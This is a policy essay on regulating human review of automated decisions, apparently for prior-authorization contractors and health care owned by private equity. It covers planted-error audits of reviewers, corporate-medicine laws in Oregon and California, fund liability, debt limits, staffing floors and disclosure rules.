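
Suppose 10% of refusals are wrong. A careful team that reverses 80% of the wrong refusals and 2% of the correct ones has an override rate of 9.8%. A careless team that reverses 17% of the wrong ones and 9% of the correct ones has the same rate. A regulator who saw only override rates couldn't tell them apart. Setting a minimum rate would give nurses a reason to reverse refusals at random.

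Planted files separate them. If an auditor slips in refusals that physicians have agreed are wrong, and others that they have agreed are right, the nurses' answers reveal s and f directly. The auditor can then rearrange the formula to estimate how often the software itself errs:

e = (o − f) / (s − f)

For the careful team this gives (9.8 − 2) / (80 − 2), or 10%, as it should. The method works only if the planted files resemble real ones and the nurses can't tell which ones are planted. Airports already test their staff this way, by adding fake weapons to X-ray images of real luggage.

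Reviewing ten planted files a day, half of them wrong refusals, would take an hour of nursing time a day and cost the contractor $15,000 a year, or 1% of its $1.5 million review budget. Having physicians prepare convincing files would cost more than that. After 20 working days, the nurses would have seen 100 planted errors. If they caught 80, their true detection rate would probably be between 72% and 88%. The regulator or an independent auditor should supply the files, since an owner preparing to sell the company would have a strong incentive to make them easy.

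The last requirement is that reviewers don't earn more for agreeing with the software, for refusing, or for finishing quickly, and that managers don't discipline them for a justified override.

| Requirement | In the four laws above? | Closest legal duty elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time or maximum caseload | No | US limits on reading cervical smears |
| Published override rates | No | EU rules on error rates in automated content moderation |
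| Tests with known errors | No | Yearly tests for people who read cervical smears |
| Pay and discipline that don't depend on agreement | No | US rules for most private health plans; EU rules for platform work |

The American rules on cervical smears show that such requirements are practical. Congress tightened them in 1988, after the Wall Street Journal reported that laboratories were paying overworked technicians by the slide and missing cancers. A technician may now read at most 100 slides a day and must take at least eight hours to read that many, or just under five minutes each. The laboratory must have a senior person reread at least 10% of the slides judged normal, and everyone who reads slides takes a yearly test on slides with known diagnoses. Technicians know when they are being tested, so the test measures their skill better than their everyday attention.

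Some laws already limit how companies can pay, discipline or dismiss human reviewers. US federal regulations for most employer and individual health plans forbid an insurer to base a reviewer's pay, promotion or dismissal on how likely the reviewer is to support denying benefits. In Europe, the Platform Work Directive requires companies such as food-delivery apps to employ enough people to oversee automated decisions about workers. The companies may not dismiss or discipline these people for doing that job, which includes overriding the software. EU countries had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026.

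Neither rule covers what the reviewer's employer earns. A WISeR physician can have a fixed salary and a secure job while the vendor, which hires and instructs the physicians, collects a quarter of the saving from each refusal. CMS could remove the vendor's incentive to refuse requests by paying a flat fee per request. The vendor would then gain by rushing reviews, so CMS would also need to plant errors and reduce the fee when reviewers missed them.

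## Rules aimed at owners, debt and disclosure

A rule that protects a reviewer's salary doesn't change the employer's earnings or how much its owners gain when it spends less on review. Lawmakers can act on owners directly by limiting what they control, making them pay for harm, capping debt or requiring disclosure. Most of the examples come from American health care, where lawmakers were thinking mainly about doctors and nurses rather than software.

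### Who may give orders to doctors

Many American states have long barred companies not owned by doctors from practising medicine. Investors get round this through a management services organisation (MSO), a company that handles a medical practice's payroll, billing and hiring for a fee. A doctor owns the practice on paper, and the investor owns the MSO. Staff of the Oregon Legislature cite an article about the ban, "A Doctrine in Name Only".

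Oregon's SB 951, passed in 2025, goes beyond formal ownership by forbidding a management services organization (MSO) to exercise "de facto control" over a practice in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws* (Elliott, Watkins and colleagues, 2026) lists the powers that count as control, including the final say over clinical staffing levels, clinical standards, diagnostic coding and how long a doctor may see a patient.

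The list doesn't mention AI, so its reach depends on how a court reads it. Suppose an MSO installs software that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal, and sets it to send doctors only the abnormal ones. Deciding which images a doctor reads looks very much like setting a clinical standard. It is less clear whether the list covers a two-minute limit on checking each AI report, because the law refers to time with a patient, though the list isn't exhaustive. The choice of product is probably the least protected. *Senate Amendments to Senate Bill 951* (Oregon Legislature, 2025), the April 2025 version of the bill, still allowed an MSO to advise and give "direction" on a practice's contracts with suppliers and vendors.

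California's *SB-351 Health facilities* (California Legislature, 2025), in force since January 2026, bars private equity groups and hedge funds from interfering with the professional judgement of doctors or dentists, for instance by deciding how many patients they see in a given period. These investors also may not control coding and billing decisions or approve the selection of medical equipment. Diagnostic AI might count as medical equipment, while software that drafts insurance claims would more naturally fall under coding and billing.

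But a fund may assist or consult on equipment and billing as long as the doctor keeps ultimate responsibility or approval. A doctor's approval of the fund's preferred software could become a formality, like a nurse's approval of a refusal. Health Law Advisor's *California Governor Signs SB 351, Strengthening the State's Corporate Practice of Medicine* adds that the requirements largely restate existing case law and guidance from the state's medical board, so the law may change less than its wording suggests.

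Neither law would cover the prior-authorization contractor, which works for insurers and isn't a medical practice. They also leave out the settings where researchers have found the most harm after buyouts, because Oregon exempts hospitals and long-term care facilities and California's law covers only physician and dental practices. Most existing arrangements in Oregon have until January 2029 to comply.

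The first test of the Oregon law ended without a ruling. In February 2026 PeaceHealth, a non-profit hospital system, announced that it would replace the local doctors who staffed three of its emergency departments with a new practice tied to ApolloMD, a management company from Georgia. The local group sued, alleging that the new practice, whose sole owner was an Illinois doctor affiliated with ApolloMD, was a front to get round the law. According to Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026), the judge learned that the companies had no written contracts and called the arrangement "a handshake and a wink". *Oregon's corporate medicine law put to test in settled PeaceHealth case* (Hernandez and DiCarlo, 2026) describes how PeaceHealth then came to terms with the local group. The court therefore never had to define de facto control.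 The case still shows that a law about control can apply to arrangements that a law about private equity would not, since PeaceHealth is a non-profit and ApolloMD described its original investors as its founders and physician leaders.

These laws may help AI oversight most by protecting people who complain. California voids contract clauses that stop doctors from commenting on the quality of care or on a fund's "revenue-increasing strategies". Oregon voids most agreements that stop doctors from criticising a management services organisation (MSO) or hospital, or from leaving for a competitor. A radiologist who thought the software's settings were unsafe could say so in public, or resign and keep working nearby. Employees revealed much of what outsiders know about the cuts at G/O Media and Meta.

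### Reviewing the purchase

Some states examine health care deals before they close. The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act enhancing the market review process* (2024), which the governor signed in January 2025, requires providers to give 60 days' notice of a change of control involving a large investor. The state's Health Policy Commission can demand the investor's financial details and require data from the provider for five years after the deal. It can also seek testimony from investors on staffing levels and "clinical workflow", which could reasonably include how doctors check AI output.

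If the commission collected review times and override rates before and after each purchase, it would have much of the data researchers now lack. It would also need the same figures from providers that didn't change owners. But the law lets the commission keep what it receives confidential. The commission can only delay a deal's closing and refer some cases to the attorney general; it can't block the deal. The law exempts venture capital firms that fund only startups and other early-stage businesses.

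California's AB 1415 has required private equity groups, hedge funds and management services organizations to report health care deals since January 2026, according to HCAI's *AB 1415 Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*. *OHCA Releases Proposed Emergency Regulations Implementing AB 1415 Reporting Requirements* (Grushkin, 2026) explains the draft rules that the state published in May. A fund would have to file 90 days before acquiring 5% of a sufficiently large provider, or before gaining certain powers, such as approving budgets or vetoing decisions, with a stake of any size. It would also have to disclose how much debt the company would carry. The state planned to put the rules into effect in August 2026, according to Mintz's *OHCA Releases Proposed Regulations Broadening Health* (2026).

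The trigger based on powers is well designed, because a fund with 4% of the shares and control of the budget could still cut reviewers. The review that follows is less useful for AI oversight because California's regulators look at costs and competition. A fund that planned to halve the time doctors spend checking AI might pass easily if prices stayed the same. Both laws are too recent for anyone to have measured their effect on care.

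### When a fund pays for its company's failures

In a buyout, the acquired company, rather than the fund, generally owes the debt. KKR bought Envision, which supplies doctors to hospitals, for $9.9 billion in 2018 and financed about $7 billion of the price with loans that Envision had to repay (Fenne, 2025, *Supplemental materials for PESP's March 25, 2025 testimony*). Envision filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Someone with a claim against such a company normally can't collect from the fund unless the fund took part in the wrongdoing or ignored the legal separation between itself and the company.

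The case against the private equity firm H.I.G. Capital is unusually relevant to nominal review because it concerned missing supervision. H.I.G. owned South Bay Mental Health Center, a chain of clinics in Massachusetts. A former employee alleged that South Bay had charged Medicaid for therapy by unlicensed staff whom nobody properly supervised. South Bay settled for $4 million in 2018 and accepted an outside monitor for five years. The state's attorney general then pursued H.I.G. and two former South Bay executives.

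As Scalzo and Weaver explain in *Private Equity Firm Hit With Record Healthcare Fraud Settlement* (2021), the private equity firm H.I.G. held a majority of the seats on South Bay's board. The attorney general said that H.I.G. had itself caused the false claims, because the board knew about the violations and rejected recommendations that would have fixed them. After a court refused to dismiss the case, H.I.G. paid $19.95 million and former South Bay executives paid $5.05 million, which HHS OIG's *Private Equity Firm and Former Mental Health Center Executives Pay $25 Million* (2021) calls the largest settlement of its kind. The journalist Nate Raymond reported that the defendants didn't admit wrongdoing. A settlement also doesn't bind other courts.

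The same reasoning could apply to AI. If Medicaid paid the contractor for decisions that a nurse had reviewed, and the fund's directors knew that nurses were approving files unread, the state could argue that the fund had caused false claims. That argument would be much harder to make if a private insurer paid, or if the contract required only that a nurse open the file.

Massachusetts has since written part of this into law. Anyone with an ownership or investment interest in a company is now also liable if they know it has made false claims on the state and don't report them within 60 days of identifying them. Any rule based on knowledge has a weakness, because directors can avoid having anything to report by never asking, for example, how often nurses overrule the software. The rule would work better if companies had to give their boards the results of tests with planted errors.

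Joint liability would go further by making a fund liable for its company's debts and court judgments, regardless of what the fund knew. The Stop Wall Street Looting Act, which Senator Elizabeth Warren first introduced in 2019, would do this, but Congress hasn't passed it. In the earlier example based on Shavell's theory, a fund with $100 million at stake cut a review that cost $1.5 million a year because the fund bore only part of the expected harm. If it had to pay the whole judgment, it would keep the review, which would save it $2.5 million in expected losses.

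That result assumes the fund still has money when the court issues its judgment. Funds pay their profits out to investors and usually dissolve after ten years, so a law would need to let courts recover some of those payments. The law would also do nothing for patients who never sue. Funds would pay for some failures they could not have prevented, so they would probably avoid companies where one mistake can lead to a very large judgment.

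### Limits on debt

A cap on debt strengthens the same incentive by giving the owners more to lose. It also lowers interest payments, which leaves more cash for reviewers. In the example, the review reduces the yearly chance of a $250 million judgment by one percentage point, so the owners keep the review only if they have more than $150 million at stake. The contractor is worth $300 million, so the law would have to limit debt to less than half of that.

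Real limits have been looser. In 2013 US bank regulators warned banks about loans that took a company's debt above six times its yearly earnings. The contractor, which earns $30 million a year, could carry $180 million of debt under that limit, leaving its owners with $120 million at stake. Keeping the review would spare them $1.2 million of expected losses, which is too little to stop them from cutting it.

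Banks reduced such lending, but Kim, Plosser and Santos found in *Macroprudential Policy and the Revolving Door of Risk* (2018) that lenders outside the banking system took over part of the business. Two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance in December 2025. A fund can also sell the company's buildings and make the company pay rent on them. Rent strained the nursing-home chain HCR ManorCare much as its debt did.

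The studies of nursing homes and workplace injuries gave some support to the idea that debt harms quality. Massachusetts legislators considered limiting debt and banning some private equity investments, but dropped both proposals before passing their law, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Massachusetts Governor Maura Healey Signs into Law a Sweeping Health Care Market*. The European Union instead restricts payouts. For two years after gaining control of a larger unlisted company, a fund generally may not pay itself more than the company's available profits.

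### What happened to the nursing-home staffing rule

A minimum staffing rule makes an owner's time horizon matter less, because no owner can legally save money by staffing below the minimum. In May 2024 the Medicare agency, CMS, issued the first detailed national minimum for nursing homes. Each home would have had to provide 3.48 hours of nursing per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides, and keep a registered nurse on site at all times. CMS expected most homes to need more staff and estimated the cost at about $43 billion over ten years.

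The rule never took full effect. A federal judge in Texas struck down its main requirements in April 2025, because Congress had already required a registered nurse for only eight hours a day and otherwise "sufficient" staff. That July Congress barred enforcement until October 2034, and CMS repealed the requirements in December. Anyone seeking a national minimum for human review of AI would probably face similar opposition, and would need Congress to write that minimum into law.

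Chen and Grabowski (2015), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, studied state staffing minimums in California and Ohio. Nursing hours per resident rose by about 5%, inspectors found fewer severe failings, and some health problems that need intensive nursing became less common. But homes met the requirement partly by hiring aides rather than qualified nurses, and they cut staff whom the rule didn't count, such as cleaners and cooks. Matsudaira (2014) looked at California alone and found that staffing rose without a clear improvement in care.

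Owners could respond to a floor on AI review in the same way. If a law required six minutes of review per file but didn't say who had to do it, the contractor could replace nurses at $60 an hour with clerks at $25. It would still provide 100 hours of review a day and would save $875,000 a year. The 2024 rule dealt with this by setting separate minimums for nurses and aides. A similar rule for AI would have to specify the reviewer's qualifications, which differ between mortgages, job applications and X-rays. A floor could also become wasteful as the software improved.

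### What a buyer ought to see

A rule that CMS issued in November 2023 requires American nursing homes to tell Medicare whether private equity funds or real estate investors own them. CMS has repeatedly postponed the deadline for existing homes to file the fuller information. Such disclosure mostly helps regulators and researchers, who could otherwise miss a change of owner hidden behind several layers of companies. It probably helps families less, because they responded little to the homes' published quality ratings.

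Requiring sellers to disclose a company's record of human review could do more to change owners' behaviour. In the earlier example, an owner with five years until the sale cut useful review if the buyer would detect less than 80% of the hidden harm. Each further tenth of the harm that the buyer detected lowered the price by $3 million. The rule could require sellers to show, for the previous three years, how long reviewers spent on each file, how often they overruled the software, and how many planted errors they caught. Three years of records would stop an owner from hiding earlier cuts by restoring careful review a few months before the sale.

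A buyer would learn the most from the planted errors, since override rates alone can mislead. An outsider should run the test, because the seller has an interest in the result.

Disclosing figures on human review won't lower a company's sale price if the buyer expects to profit from weak review, as UnitedHealth may have expected when it bought naviHealth. In prior authorization, the seller would therefore have to give the figures to a regulator as well as to the buyer.

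### Reporting twice a year

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, has proposed letting listed companies report results twice a year instead of every quarter. Companies that reported less often would have fewer earnings targets, and so fewer occasions to cut reviewers' time to meet one.

Research on whether this would work is divided. In *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia*, Kraft, Vashishtha and Venkatachalam (2018) found that investment by American companies fell substantially after they began reporting more often, moving from yearly to half-yearly and then quarterly reports between 1950 and 1970. Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2017) found that Britain's requirement for quarterly updates, in force from 2007 to 2014, had no significant effect on investment when it began or when it ended. Fewer than one in ten companies stopped giving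 quarterly updates within about a year of the requirement ending. American companies might likewise keep publishing quarterly figures because analysts expect them.

Many investors oppose letting companies report semiannually instead of quarterly. The CFA Institute and other professional bodies warned that it would widen information gaps (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). In a survey, most investors preferred quarterly reports (Cohn, 2026, *Investors oppose semiannual reporting, says poll*). Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, worries that giving companies a choice would make the market less standardised.

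The SEC was still pursuing the proposal in August 2026, according to *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) by Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the proposal. The campaign counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, though people who write to a regulator are not a random sample of investors. The chairman attributed the letters to a misunderstanding.

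The change seems likely to have little effect on human review, good or bad. Quarterly accounts don't show how long reviewers spend on a file, so outsiders would lose little information about oversight. Most companies owned by private equity funds have no listed shares, so the change wouldn't affect their owners.

### Would the rules drive away capital?

In May 2026 the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, asked Congress and regulators to make ownership more transparent, enforce competition law more strictly and protect doctors' clinical independence from investors. AJMC reports that most private equity purchases escape federal merger review because they fall below the $111.4 million threshold. A fund can therefore dominate a local market by buying many small practices one after another. In 28% of metropolitan areas, a single private equity firm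 has more than 30% of the market in at least one medical specialty.

In merger reviews, regulators assess whether customers will still have a choice of supplier. This matters for AI oversight because customers who can leave give owners a reason to check carefully, as the earlier finding on nurse availability in competitive nursing-home markets suggests.

The private equity industry replies that health care needs its money and that such rules will drive that money away. The prediction is plausible, since Epstein Becker Green's *Oregon SB 951, Regulating the Corporate Practice of Medicine* (2025) says the Oregon law is certain to affect corporate investment in the state's medical sector. The need can also be real. PeaceHealth said it turned to ApolloMD because annual visits to its busiest emergency department were rising from about 55,000 to more than 80,000. Private equity also seems to have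 saved some newspapers from closing, and deaths from heart attacks fell after the largest hospital buyout.

A rule deters more capital the more it reduces investors' returns. If debt is capped at 50% of the purchase price, the fund that buys the contractor must put in $150 million instead of $100 million. If the business then gains 20% in value, the fund's return is 40% instead of 60%, so it would bid less and some owners wouldn't sell. A requirement to report planted-error tests costs investors far less. It should deter mainly those who expected to profit from review that nobody could check, and losing them would be a benefit.

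### When rules on owners add something

Rules on review should usually come first, because they apply to every company. UnitedHealth and Meta had no planned sale, and limits on private equity would not have applied to either. If a regulator could test the contractor's nurses with planted files and fine the company enough for the errors they missed, it wouldn't need to know who owned the contractor.

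Rules on owners become useful when rules on the company alone fail. A fine can't deter a company that has too little money to pay it, so the owners have to guarantee payment or put more of their own money into the company. A duty on the company alone also doesn't reach a fund that controls the company's board and leaves known violations uncorrected, as the attorney general alleged happened in the South Bay case. If the errors will surface only after the company is sold, the buyer bears the cost of the fine unless it learned about the problem in time to lower its offer.

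None of these rules corrects a payment formula that rewards refusals. A fund that shares liability for the contractor's mistakes would still gain from every wrongful refusal that no patient challenged, and so would a family that had owned the contractor for 50 years.

| Measure | How it acts | Evidence | Cost | Main way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on investors' control | Investors can't set clinical staffing or standards | One settled case in Oregon; no results for patients yet | Legal work, perhaps less investment | A doctor approves whatever the investor suggests |
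| Review of deals | Regulators see debt and control rights before the purchase | Too new to judge | Delay of two or three months, sometimes more | Buying businesses that the law doesn't cover |
| Liability for funds | The fund pays for harm | The H.I.G. settlement, and theory | Funds avoid risky businesses | Directors avoid learning of violations; the fund pays out its money early |
| Limits on debt | Owners have more to lose and the company has more cash | Indebted nursing homes cut staff more after buyouts | Lower returns and fewer purchases | Selling buildings and renting them back; lenders outside the rules |
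| Staffing floors | Owners can't save by cutting hours below the minimum | About 5% more nursing hours in two states; mixed results for care | About $43 billion over ten years for the 2024 rule | Cheaper staff |
| Ownership disclosure | Regulators and researchers can trace decisions to owners | Little sign that families use published information | Paperwork | Layers of holding companies |
| Disclosure of review at sale | Buyers pay less for a company with weak review | Theory only | Small: about $15,000 a year in nursing time for the contractor, plus test files | Easy test files; buyers who profit from weak review |
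| Half-yearly reporting | Listed companies face fewer earnings targets | American and British studies disagree | Less information for investors | Companies keep publishing quarterly figures |
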